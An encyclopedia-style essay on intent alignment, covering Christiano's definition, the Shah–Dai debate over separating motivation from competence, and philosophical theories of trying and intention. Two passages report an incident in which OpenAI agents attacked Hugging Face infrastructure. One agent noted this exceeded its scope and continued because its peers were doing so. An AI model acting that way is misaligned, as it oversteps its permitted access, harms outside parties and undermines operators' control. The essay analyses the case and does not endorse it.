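# Intent alignment and the problem of defining what an AI system is trying to do

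## What does it mean for an AI to be trying to do what someone wants?

Intent alignment is a requirement that some researchers place on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A system is intent-aligned with a particular person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. It is narrower than many other uses of the word "alignment" because it concerns only what a system is trying to do, not how well the system does it.

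The usual definition comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano researched alignment at OpenAI and came to run its language model alignment team. He had earlier used "the alignment problem" to mean building systems that share human preferences, and had treated this narrower problem as part of "the AI control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. By the time Christiano explained the idea to Filan (2021), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the narrower problem was called intent alignment.

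### The well-meaning assistant

Christiano models an aligned AI on a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant can still make mistakes. If H asks for a clear desk, the assistant might misunderstand and throw away papers that H meant to keep. The assistant might also fail to foresee a side effect, such as a cleaner stripping the desk's varnish. Or the assistant might move the lamp, knowing that the corner will be dark but not that H likes to read there. All of these assistants are aligned on Christiano's definition. So is an AI system that tries to build a second aligned system and produces an unaligned one by mistake.

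More knowledge or better judgement about when to ask questions would make these assistants better without making them more aligned. An aligned assistant decides whether to check with H by guessing how much the decision matters to H, how likely its current guess is to be right and how annoying the question would be. It can misjudge any of these and still be aligned. However, Christiano says it may make no sense to ask whether an assistant is aligned if it cannot recognise H or communicate with H.

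A recent incident seems to fall outside the errors Christiano allows. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent noted that exploiting outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope. It then reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and concluded that they should continue. Christiano would allow for an agent misreading the scope, but this agent's written reasoning suggests that it had read the scope correctly.

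Christiano told Filan that a bad employee is a fair comparison for a misaligned system, but that the scale is different. Once machines do virtually all the important cognitive work, he said, it is as if every human had ten bad employees. Christiano treats motive as the urgent part of the problem and sets ability aside because he worries about systems that competently pursue goals that conflict with those of the people they work for.

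### Apples, oranges and two readings

"Trying to do what H wants" has two readings, which philosophers of language call *de dicto* ("about what is said") and *de re* ("about the thing"). On the *de dicto* reading, A's goal is to do what H wants, whatever that turns out to be. On the *de re* reading, H wants some particular thing, and A is trying to do that thing.

Christiano uses an example to distinguish the de dicto and de re readings of "A is trying to do what H wants." Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. A is still trying to do what H wants in the de dicto sense, but not in the de re sense, because H wants oranges and A is trying to buy apples. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so he counts A as aligned.

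The reverse case is a second system, B, that is fixated on oranges and has no interest in H. B buys oranges, which delights H. B is trying to do the very thing that H wants, so the de re reading is true and the de dicto reading is false. As long as H's tastes stay the same, B seems to serve H better than A does. But if H stops liking oranges, A will change what it buys once it learns this, while B will keep buying oranges.

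Carlsmith (2022) writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the de dicto reading requires A to have something like a hypothesis about what H wants and to act on it. This differs from sharing H's values, since a system that shares H's enthusiasm for apples can pursue them without any thought of H. Carlsmith suspects that people sometimes overlook this difference. If Carlsmith is right, a system too simple to represent H cannot be intent-aligned, even if it is useful, which is consistent with Christiano's minimum requirement.

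Christiano grants that someone could defend the de re reading or an even broader definition. He objects to both on practical grounds, because they include other problems, such as finding out what H's preferences really are, that he considers much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

### Intending and achieving

Intent alignment differs from outcome alignment, which holds when A brings about what H wants, whatever A's motives. The apple-buyer is intent aligned but not outcome aligned, and the reverse is true of the orange fanatic.

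A separate distinction is between what H wants A to do and what H wants from life. The first is usually a small part of the second. Someone who uses an AI system to keep their accounts may care far more about their children's happiness, and still not want the system to do anything about it. Combining the two distinctions gives four conditions.

| | What H wants A to do (keep the accounts) | H's deeper goals (happy children) |
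|---|---|---|
| **A is trying to bring it about** | Intent alignment | A pursues H's goals at large, perhaps unasked |
| **A in fact brings it about** | Outcome alignment | A advances H's goals at large, perhaps by luck |

The entries in the right-hand column have no settled names. The columns describe the same thing if H wants A to work out H's deeper goals and pursue them.

Much everyday talk of alignment belongs in the bottom row. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes one common usage in which a system is misaligned whenever its outputs fall short of the most competent outputs possible. By that standard, the apple-buyer and a language model that gets a date wrong are both misaligned. The paper also identifies a usage that grew out of worries about AI systems taking power from humans, in which a system is misaligned if it optimises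 for undesirable effects. Intent alignment is worded like the first usage but is much closer in meaning to the second.

Although people ultimately care about outcomes, Großmann explains that a system's results don't reliably reveal its motives, since an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. Unless somebody specifies in advance what H intended, almost any bad result can also be called unintended later, and "misaligned" comes to mean only that something went wrong.

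### A mouse and three technical terms

Attempts to define "trying" precisely rely on three terms from decision theory and machine learning, which can be introduced with a small example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). A mouse stands between two squares. A piece of cheese lies in the left or right square with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which before it moves.

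A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the system can observe. This mouse can observe two situations, and suppose that in both it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8:

- cheese on the left: go left with probability 0.8, right with probability 0.2;
- cheese on the right: go right with probability 0.8, left with probability 0.2.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, the expected utility of the mouse's policy (its average utility over many runs) is 0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1, and one that moved at random would score 0.

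A *reward function* is the same kind of object, but a trainer uses its numbers as a signal, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward.

An observer can estimate the mouse's policy by watching it for long enough, and the trainer knows the reward function because the trainer chose it. The mouse's own utility function, which describes what the mouse is trying to get, is different from both. It is a hypothesis about the mouse, and the difficulty is saying what would make that hypothesis true.

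Outcomes alone are weak evidence for such a hypothesis. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a variant in which the mouse is on an icy floor. It moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse must choose before it learns which. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Even the best choice therefore fails three times in ten, and seeing the mouse get the cheese once favours the hypothesis that it chose right over the hypothesis that it chose left by only seven to three.

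### Two undefined terms

Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise". He hopes it corresponds to a more precise concept that marks a real division in the world, but thinks it may not become clear whether it does until the field has made significant progress.

Nobody knows quite how words such as "intention", "incentive" or "motive" apply to an AI system. Christiano rejects the idea that a system's motive is whatever its training optimised. He compares training to natural selection, which optimised humans for reproductive fitness, and argues that it would still be wrong to say that humans have an incentive to maximise it.

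Suppose a trainer rewards a mouse for reaching the cheese but happens to put the cheese on the right every time. A mouse that follows the smell of cheese collects the full reward, and so does a mouse that just turns right. The reward therefore doesn't show which kind of mouse the training has produced. The trainer can tell when the cheese is on the left, because only the mouse that follows the smell will go to it.

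Another shortcut is to ask the system what it is trying to do. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) dismisses this because we would not know whether to trust the answer. It adds that researchers do not know how to express "trying to do something" mathematically, and that it is unclear whether current systems have intentions at all. AI systems have changed enormously since 2021, but researchers have made much less progress on this question. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) admits that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, frontier systems have, and that alignment research therefore deals in practice only with behaviour. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) opens by asking whether large language models have goals, and treats the question as still debated.

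Carlsmith cites a rival definition by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, under which a system is intent-aligned if the policy that best serves its "behavioral objective" would be aligned with humans. This definition avoids the word "trying" but leaves the same problem, because someone still has to say what a system's behavioral objective is.

The other undefined term is "what H wants", which Christiano thinks is even more problematic than "trying". In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks which of several things an AI system should align with, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can conflict even in a simple task. If H tells A to order cigarettes and has bought them before, placing the order fits H's instruction and apparent preference, but it goes against H's interests, and a better-informed H might prefer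 that A not place it. It is also unclear who H is, since the wishes in question might be those of a company, a country or everyone.

What H wants and what it means for A to be trying to do it are separate questions, at least to a first approximation. Even if H's wishes were perfectly clear and written down, it would still be unclear what it takes for A to be trying to fulfil them. The second question is the subject here, with H's wishes taken as given.

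### What a formal definition would have to supply

A formal definition of trying would be a rule. Its inputs would be a system and the surroundings in which the system acts, and its output would be what the system is trying to do, with a measure of how strongly:

(system, surroundings) → {(goal 1, strength 1), (goal 2, strength 2), …}

A would then be intent-aligned with H if "do what H wants" counted as a goal of A and was strong enough to prevail over any conflicting goals. Writing a rule of this form is easy, but it is hard to find one that gives the right answers in cases where people already have firm opinions.

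The most familiar case is error. A mouse that smells an old rind on the left and goes left, when the cheese is on the right, is still trying to get cheese. To classify this case correctly, the rule for determining what a system is trying to do must consider what the system believes as well as what it does.

The rule must also allow for limited competence. A mouse that reaches the cheese eight times in ten should still count as seeking cheese, even if a better mouse is possible, and MacDermott and colleagues design their measure to cover every level of competence for this reason. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also argue that a measure must separate having a goal from having the capacity to reach it. They imagine a grid with no cheese, where every route is equally good and a mouse searching for cheese looks just like a mouse wandering about.

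Success by accident should not count as trying. Kenton and colleagues observe in *Discovering Agents* that a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but the rock is not trying to stop anything. The answer also should not depend on arbitrary units. Scoring the cheese at +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1 describes the same preference, so it should give the same strength.

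Real systems will often have several goals at once. A mouse may want both to get cheese and to avoid the cat, and an assistant may sincerely want to help H but also want to look good. Some goals are means to others. An assistant who works only for wages is trying to do what H wants for as long as H pays. In such cases, a rule that identified only one goal would leave out what an operator most needs to know.

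A goal can also be described at different levels of detail. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Intent alignment depends on this kind of distinction. A mouse that fetches cheese and a mouse that fetches whatever its owner wants behave the same way whenever the owner wants cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement reflects how well the observer's formal model fits the system. If they are right, the rule needs the observer's model as a third input, and two careful observers could disagree about what A is trying to do without either making a mistake.

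## Why separate motivation from competence?

Christiano leaves knowledge and skill out of his definition, although H cares about those too, because he thinks this is a good way to divide the work of making AI safe. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, spelled out the reasoning in the discussion of Christiano's post. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI safety and decision theory, then questioned whether the division is sound.

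All three wanted AI systems that do what people want them to do. Shah contrasted two ways of breaking that goal into parts:

- The *definition-optimisation split*: state the desired behaviour, often as a utility function, then build a system that maximises it.
- The *motivation-competence split*: build a system that is trying to do what H wants, then make it able enough to succeed.

Suppose H wants A to keep the accounts. Under the definition-optimisation split, someone writes a function that scores every possible state of the books, along with anything else A might affect, and gives that function to an optimiser. Under the motivation-competence split, the designers first try to build a system with the attitude of a conscientious bookkeeper, then work on its accounting skills.

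### Shah's case for starting with motivation

Shah mainly argues that the major, urgent difficulty lies in motivation. A system that is trying to help can still blunder, but he thinks its blunders are much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He allows for exceptions, such as a well-meaning system that builds an unaligned successor. Splitting the problem into definition and optimisation instead leaves danger in both halves, because the definition might omit something H cares about and the optimiser might behave badly in conditions its designers never tested.

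Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, adds that AI systems may become more competent over time anyway, but aligning them will probably remain a challenge however sophisticated they become. His *AI alignment landscape* (2019) puts alignment, competence and coping with the impacts of AI under separate headings. Commenting on it, Shah says he worries less about whether a system's abilities are reliable, because a well-motivated system will hopefully check with people before it does anything unusual and irreversible. The motivation itself still has to persist in unfamiliar conditions, so he expects that designers may need techniques such as adversarial training, which means training a system on inputs likely to make it fail.

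People are another source of encouragement. Shah can easily imagine a person who is sincerely trying to help him, but not one who knows how to derive the best behaviour for his goals or who could carry out the optimal plan for an arbitrary goal. Human assistants show that good motivation is possible in humans, which is only partly reassuring because an AI system may not start out with human motives.

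Shah also expects small errors to do less damage. He appeals to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises for it. Suppose H wants a clear desk, and a programmer defines utility as minus the number of papers on it. A weak optimiser might move some papers to a drawer. A powerful one might shred them all, including a signed contract, and then stop H from putting down any more. The definition was slightly wrong, and the damage grew with the power of the optimiser.

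An assistant that wants to help slightly less than it should would probably still leave the contract alone. Shah's optimism here draws on Christiano's ideas about *corrigibility*, roughly a disposition to let people correct you and to help them do it. A nearly corrigible system might help people fix its remaining flaws and so improve over time. Shah admits that a lot depends on what "slightly worse" motivation means.

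Separating motivation from competence also allows an assistant to find out what the user wants by asking. An assistant that is trying to help can ask whether a contract may be discarded, whereas someone writing a utility function has to decide that in advance.

Shah concedes that this is imprecise and informal. The definition-optimisation split can use the mathematics of expected utility, but there is no comparable mathematics for "trying". Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, finds the idea so ill-defined that she would do without it. Few people had worked on the motivation-competence split, so it wasn't obvious that the approach would lead to progress. This weakens another of Shah's arguments, that years of modelling AI systems as expected utility maximisers had produced many negative results and few positive ones, because an approach that hardly anyone has tried has had little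 chance to produce negative results. Shah also expects many researchers to object that any sufficiently intelligent system will look like a utility maximiser, though he does not find this convincing.

Researchers still treat motivation as a separate problem. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith discusses controlling both the motivations of AI systems and their options. Options differ from competence, which Shah pairs with motivation, because people can restrict a system's options however competent it is.

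### Helping people into the wrong values

Dai agreed with most of Shah's list, but disagreed that all the urgent problems fall under motivation. A system could sincerely try to help H and still be bad at helping H understand H's own values, or at protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems. Christiano's definition classifies these as failures of competence, and Dai thought this classification implied that they were less important.

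Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those in their training, and an adversary can search for inputs that fool them. Dai sees no reason to think human values are more robust, and worries that a helpful AI system could corrupt them. The system might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It might invent something more addictive than any video game. If H asks for help with a moral question, it might come up with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. In each case, H ends up with worse values even though the system is trying to do what H wants.

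Other people's systems could also corrupt H's values on purpose. Dai argues that attack is easier than defence here. A system trying to change someone's mind can check whether it has succeeded, so it can learn from practice. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to teach a machine to do this. Alignment doesn't remove the threat, because a system aligned with Alice will help her manipulate Bob if she wants to.

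Shah replied that a well-motivated system would probably realise that it should help people understand their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Dai agreed that realising this is easy but thought that helping is much harder. Even which actions count as "high-impact" depends on one's values. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think all their resources should go towards stopping humanity from spreading it through space. That person would see spending money on anything else as an irreversible loss.

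Shah's more modest idea was that an AI system could check before doing anything that a human would find crazy, much as most employees have a sense of which decisions need their manager's approval. But if H's judgement is reliable only in familiar situations, as Dai believes, asking H about a very unfamiliar one isn't safe either. The system would have to break the question into smaller ones that H can handle, which takes competence. Shah suggested gradually expanding what the system does, so that cautious people have time to work out what they want.

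Shah thought that people would have to solve most of these problems by coordinating, perhaps by holding back some technologies. Dai asked why this wouldn't make motivation less urgent too, since people could also coordinate to delay AI until they had solved that. Shah answered that it is easier to agree on norms for things that don't exist yet than to interrupt a process already under way. AI itself once didn't exist, though, and Dai asked whether people should have expected an agreement to stop it back then. This seems to me<br>

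 a strong reply, because people did not reach one.

Christiano accepted that the corruption of values is a real problem, but he gave rough numbers for treating misalignment as more pressing. He put the chance of clearly superhuman AI within 20 "subjective" years at more than one in three, and guessed that misalignment would destroy about 20% of the future's value in those cases:

1/3 × 20% ÷ 20 years ≈ 0.3% of the future's value per year

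He guessed that trying to influence how society's values change would be perhaps ten times less cost-effective. Dai thought the two risks were comparable and put each above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within that period.

Dai and Christiano disagreed less about what to do. Dai estimated that about twenty people were working full time on motivation and knew of nobody working on the corruption of values. Dai argued that even if the second risk were ten times smaller, at least two people should work on it. Christiano said that ten to one was about the right ratio. He also conceded that it is bad to use a definition to settle research priorities, and said that intent alignment was meant to pick out one important problem, not all of them. In a 2021 conversation with Filan, he said that, apart from misalignment, the risk that scared him most was that humanity's thinking about what it wants would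 go down a bad path. People who had gone down such a path would be happy with where they were, so nobody would point out the mistake.

Dai and Christiano disagreed partly about the word "wants". Dai had taken it to mean H's current understanding of what H wants, in which case a system could be aligned while faithfully serving H's mistakes. Christiano meant something more idealised and hard to define, which H can be wrong about. On his reading, an aligned system would at least try not to corrupt H's values, but its success would still depend on its competence. Dai's objection is therefore a good reason not to equate "motivation" with "urgent", but it doesn't show that motivation and competence are inseparable.

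### Why a utility function is easier to plug in

Dai also objected that splitting the problem into motivation and competence doesn't produce parts that people can solve independently before combining the solutions. Dai thinks that splitting it into definition and optimisation does.

An expected utility maximiser chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and u is the utility function. The mouse on the icy floor gets the cheese with probability 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese is worth −1, going right scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and going left scores −0.4, so a maximiser goes right. Now suppose that the cheese is poisoned, and swap the two utilities. The scores swap as well, and the same maximiser goes left.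 The programmer changed u and left everything else alone. If somebody later builds a better maximiser, the programmer can plug the same u into it.

Dai's example of a solution to the motivation problem is a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help H. The imitation has the right motives, but it is only as capable as the person, and there is no clear way to transfer its wish to help to a more capable system. Building a more competent assistant therefore requires either finding a way to improve this particular imitation or solving motivation and competence together.

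Shah largely agreed. He said that nobody can formally specify the "type signature" of motivation in a way that would let people solve competence separately, and he expected this would probably remain true. In programming, a type signature states what kind of input a function takes and what kind it returns. A utility function takes an outcome and returns a number, and a maximiser can use any function that does this. Motives have no agreed type signature. Shah also thought that some systems, probably including every deep learning system of the time, are too weak for talk of their motivation to make sense. He hoped to solve motivation first and leave competence for later, which doesn't require the two solutions to be interchangeable parts.

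A utility function is easy to plug in even when it is wrong, which is a drawback given Shah's earlier argument about Goodhart's law. The programmer who counted papers on the desk can plug that function into a stronger maximiser as easily as a correct one.

### The imitation and the oracle

Dai thought that the line between motivation and competence was unclear even in principle, and used the imitation to make the point. The case goes as follows:

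1. Engineers build an imitation of a well-meaning person who wants to help H.
2. To make it more competent, they let it consult an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that answers questions.
3. The imitation isn't very careful and asks an unsafe question.
4. The question causes the oracle to start optimising for something harmful.
5. The oracle destroys the world.

Shah first called this a failure of competence. The imitation would presumably say it didn't want the world destroyed, and it presumably didn't foresee that its question would have this effect. Christiano treats an aligned system that builds an unaligned one by mistake in the same way.

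Dai replied that it looks like a failure of motivation too, because once the oracle starts its harmful optimisation, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what H wants. If only the motives of the part in charge counted, intent alignment would exclude *inner alignment*, the problem of making sure that the optimisation inside a system is aimed at the right thing. Dai added that if safety researchers worked out beforehand which questions were safe to ask, it would be very odd not to count this as helping to solve the motivation problem for the combined system.

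Shah then realised that he had been judging the imitation alone, while Dai had been judging the imitation and oracle together. Shah would call the imitation intent-aligned and say that a list of safe questions makes it more competent. He preferred not to apply the concept of intent alignment to the combination, because it contains several agents. If pressed, he would say the combination fails on motivation, mostly because it has no single motivation. He didn't think the definition-optimisation split gave a clear answer either.

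This answer created a problem for Christiano's own research. He had proposed training AI systems to approximate HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH also contains many agents. Dai pointed out that if the idea of motivation doesn't apply to such systems, Christiano couldn't use it to describe what he was trying to build.

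Christiano disagreed with Shah's restriction. He said that, to the extent that "trying" is a useful concept, it applies as well to a system of many agents as to a single agent. The oracle is not aligned when someone asks it a question that sets off harmful optimisation. The combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such a question, but it may be aligned in others.

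Shah came round to roughly this view. He now said the key point was that this particular combination had no single thing it was trying to do, and that one can call it "not intent-aligned" without saying what it is trying to do instead. He thought HCH might be one of the few coherent systems of many agents. Dai doubted that even HCH was coherent. The person at the top might ask for a good approximation of H's utility function, and then ask which action would maximise it. The person would ask each question in a sincere attempt to help, but together the questions recreate the danger of optimising a slightly wrong definition. Copies further down might also work on conflicting subgoals.

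### Systems that try to do several things

Christiano's explanation relies on coherence. If the parts of a system have settled on a compromise in which no part can do better without another doing worse, it makes sense to ask what the whole system is trying to do. An incoherent system may be trying to do many things. Christiano said he usually had roughly coherent systems in mind. For incoherent ones he offered a more careful wording, which he said wasn't great either. It counts an AI, A, as aligned with a human, H, only when H wants everything A is trying to do, and it allows for H wanting several different things.

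The new wording gives the right answer about the oracle, since the combined system is trying to do at least one thing that H doesn't want. But it has trouble with simpler cases such as a rock, which trivially counts as aligned because it isn't trying to do anything. Christiano uses "benign" for incoherent systems and for things that don't resemble optimisers, and that seems a better description of the rock.

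The apple-buyer is a harder case. It is trying to buy apples, which H doesn't want, so it is misaligned under a literal reading of the new wording. Christiano clearly doesn't intend this, because he says elsewhere in the exchange that an aligned system may pursue harmful subgoals if it has mistaken beliefs. So the wording must apply only to what A pursues for its own sake. A formal version would need to list A's goals and also separate its ends from its means.

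Even a system with a single stated objective may not have a single aim. AIXI is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Christiano says that even AIXI can put considerable optimisation power into things other than reward, including when it seems to "know" that its actions won't bring any. If any system had a single aim, one would expect it to be AIXI. One could say that AIXI has the right goal and sometimes suffers failures of inner alignment, but Christiano doubts that this description is very useful.

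If Christiano is right about AIXI, definition and optimisation don't separate as cleanly as Dai suggests, because giving a system a utility function doesn't guarantee that it pursues only that function. Dai and Christiano agreed that systems of many agents fall outside the definition-optimisation split. Dai saw this as a point in the split's favour, because it is at least clear where the split applies. Christiano replied that the AI systems people are likely to build probably fall outside it too.

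The oracle case also shows that a judgement about A's motivation depends on where one draws A's boundary. The imitation is aligned but the combination isn't, although the events are the same. The choice of boundary also matters for real systems. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were working alongside others, and one of them cited its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. An investigator could ask what that agent or the whole group was trying to do, but the group may not have had a single aim.

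Christiano's answer makes alignment depend on the situation as well. Dai asked when an AI system itself could then be called intent-aligned, and suggested that this might be when people can reasonably expect to keep the system out of situations where its alignment fails. By that standard, H would need to know which situations those are before relying on A.

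## What do philosophers mean by trying, intending and having a goal?

Philosophers have several theories of what "trying" means, and a formal definition for AI alignment could start from any of them. The theories differ mainly in whether they define trying by the mental states that cause behaviour, by the reasons a person would give for it, or by behaviour alone.

### The climber's grip

In 1963, the American philosopher Donald Davidson set out what is now the most widely accepted theory of intentional action. On his view, an intentional action has a *primary reason*, a desire paired with a belief. For example, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. The desire and belief make sense of the trip from Larry's point of view, and they also cause it.

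Davidson needed the claim about causes because people often have reasons they don't act on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. This desire and belief make equally good sense of the trip. If Larry really went for the haircut, something must distinguish the reason he acted on from the one he merely had. Davidson's answer is that only the reason he acted on caused him to go. The same question arises for an AI system that is disposed both to help H and to win H's praise, since either disposition could explain a polite answer.

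In its simplest form, the causal theory is a one-line definition:

an event is an intentional action of an agent if and only if certain mental states of the agent cause it.

Davidson himself supplied the standard counterexample. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. This want and belief "might so unnerve him as to cause him to loosen his hold". The right mental states have then caused the right movement, but the climber didn't let go intentionally or even try to.

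Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. The deviation can also occur after the agent has acted. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. This man did try to kill his victim, but it seems wrong to say that he killed him intentionally.

Philosophers have proposed many repairs. One requires the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement, with no attack of nerves in between. Another requires the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who was letting go on purpose would open his hand differently if the rope were sticky, whereas the unnerved climber would not. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that what matters is whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening, and that the mistake was to look only at what happens before the action.

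Sensitivity and guidance are the most useful repairs for someone studying machines, because they suggest an experiment. Suppose the smell of cheese excites the mouse on the icy floor so much that it loses its footing and slides into the cheese. Its appetite caused the slide, but it wasn't trying to slide. An experimenter could test this by moving the cheese while the mouse is in motion. A mouse that was running to the cheese would try to turn, while one that was only sliding would keep going in the same direction.

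Davidson doubted that anyone could state exactly how desires and beliefs must cause an action for it to be intentional. Before we can apply the theory to a neural network, we also need to know which of the network's states are desires and beliefs.

Some philosophers try to explain actions without appealing to causes. They say that an explanation of an action gives its purpose, and that what the agent would have done in other circumstances can show which purpose was the real one. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would still have eaten it had it not been delicious, but would have left it had it been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. We could test the praise-seeking assistant in the same way, by seeing what it does when H will never learn who helped. This approach relies heavily on claims about what would have happened, and those claims raise problems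 of their own.

### Why is he pumping?

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If someone asks why you are standing on the hosepipe and you answer that you didn't know you were, the question doesn't apply in that sense, so you weren't standing on it intentionally.

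Anscombe's main example is a man working a pump. If someone asks why he is moving his arm up and down, the answer is that he is pumping water. He is pumping water to fill the tank of a house, and he is filling the tank because the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people who live there. These are all descriptions of the same behaviour, ordered from means to end. His arm may also be tapping out a rhythm that he hasn't noticed. That description is equally true, but if someone asks why he is doing it, he has no reason to give.

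Anscombe also thought that people normally know what they are intentionally doing without having to watch themselves do it. She imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in the shopping, but if the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the record. An intention is like the shopper's list because it is the standard that the action has to meet.

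An engineer who infers a system's goal from its behaviour is like the detective in Anscombe's example, who lists what a shopper buys. The engineer's description may be accurate and still not reveal that the system meant to do something else. Anscombe's method of asking "Why?" relies on speakers who usually know what they are doing and are willing to tell. Language models readily answer such questions, but researchers don't know whether to trust an AI system's answer, as Kenton, Everitt and colleagues pointed out.

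### Two targets and one prize

"Intent alignment" has intention in its name, but Christiano defined it in terms of trying. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued that trying and intending are different. He rejected what he called the *Simple View*, that doing something intentionally requires intending to do it.

Bratman imagines himself playing a video game in which he steers a missile towards a target. He is skilled, but the game is hard and he doubts that he will succeed. If he hits the target through his skill, he hits it intentionally. He then adds a second game and plays one with each hand. Finally, he learns that the games are linked. Hitting either target wins a prize, but nobody can hit both, because the machines shut down if both missiles are about to strike.

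It can still be sensible to play both games. Suppose that Bratman has a one in five chance with each hand, whatever the other hand is doing. By playing one game he would win 20% of the time. By playing both, he has exactly one missile on course with probability

2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32,

and the machines shut down only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. On these assumptions, playing both is better for anyone whose chance with each hand is below one half.

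Suppose he plays both and hits target 1. Bratman's argument then runs as follows:

1. He hit target 1 intentionally, since he was trying to hit it and succeeded through skill.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intended to hit target 1.
3. He was trying for target 2 in just the same way, so he must have intended to hit that as well.
4. He knew that he couldn't hit both, and it is irrational to intend two things that one believes are incompatible.
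5. But he did nothing irrational. So the Simple View is false.

Step 4 depends on what intentions are for. Bratman thinks they are parts of plans, which people use to coordinate what they do over time and with each other. A plan that can't be carried out doesn't help them do this. Desires don't have this function, so someone can reasonably want both to play basketball this afternoon and to finish a paper, knowing there isn't time for both. Bratman thinks trying is like desire in this respect.

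Defenders of the Simple View could reply that all Bratman did intentionally was hit one target or the other, which he can consistently intend. He answers that the sight of target 1 guided one hand and that he stopped because he saw he had hit target 1, so he wasn't just firing in the general direction of both. Other philosophers have suggested that it may be reasonable to intend incompatible things when this improves one's chances. Bratman thinks this is unnecessary, because the player can improve his chances just as much by trying for each target without intending to hit each.

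I find Bratman's reply convincing, and it affects what a formal definition should allow. Suppose H wants one ticket to a concert, and A applies to two sellers who will both cancel if both applications succeed. A is trying to get a ticket from each. A rule that inferred A's goals from a single consistent plan would miss one of these attempts or classify A as confused.

Bratman also separates what a person intends from what the person knowingly causes. In his example, he expects that running a marathon will wear down his sneakers, but he doesn't intend to wear them down. A sign of this is that he plans how to reach the track by nine but not how to wear down his sneakers. But Bratman thinks he would still be wearing them down intentionally if they were a family heirloom and he noticed the damage as he ran.

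The cleaner in Christiano's example strips the varnish from H's desk by accident. We can imagine a worse cleaner, modelled on Bratman's runner, who knows that the fluid will strip the varnish but uses it anyway because it is quick. This cleaner is neither trying nor planning to ruin the desk, so a list of what the cleaner is trying to do would contain nothing that H objects to. To count the cleaner as misaligned, we have to say that somebody really trying to do what H wants would have cared about the varnish.

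### Trying when it is easy, and trying to commit a crime

People seldom say that someone is trying to do something unless they expect it to be difficult. But Jennifer Hornsby argued in *Actions* (1980) that every action involves trying. Suppose an onlooker wrongly believes that a woman's arm is paralysed and says that she is trying to raise it. She raises it easily. The onlooker was wrong about the arm but seems to have been right that she was trying. Whether she was trying can't depend on what the onlooker believes, so she was trying even though it was easy.

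The psychologist William James described a patient who mistakenly thought he was raising his anaesthetised arm. The patient had presumably tried, though nothing moved. If he tried in the same sense as someone who does raise an arm, as Hornsby's view implies, an agent can try to do something without producing any behaviour for an observer to record.

Criminal law needs a theory of trying because a person can be guilty of an attempt that was bound to fail. Gideon Yaffe, a philosopher of law, gives one in *Attempts* (2010). On his account, someone tries to do something when an intention that commits them to it guides what they do. A man who buys talcum powder believing it is cocaine has tried to buy cocaine, because his intention committed him to the powder's being cocaine. The unnerved climber hasn't tried to drop anybody, because no intention guided his hand.

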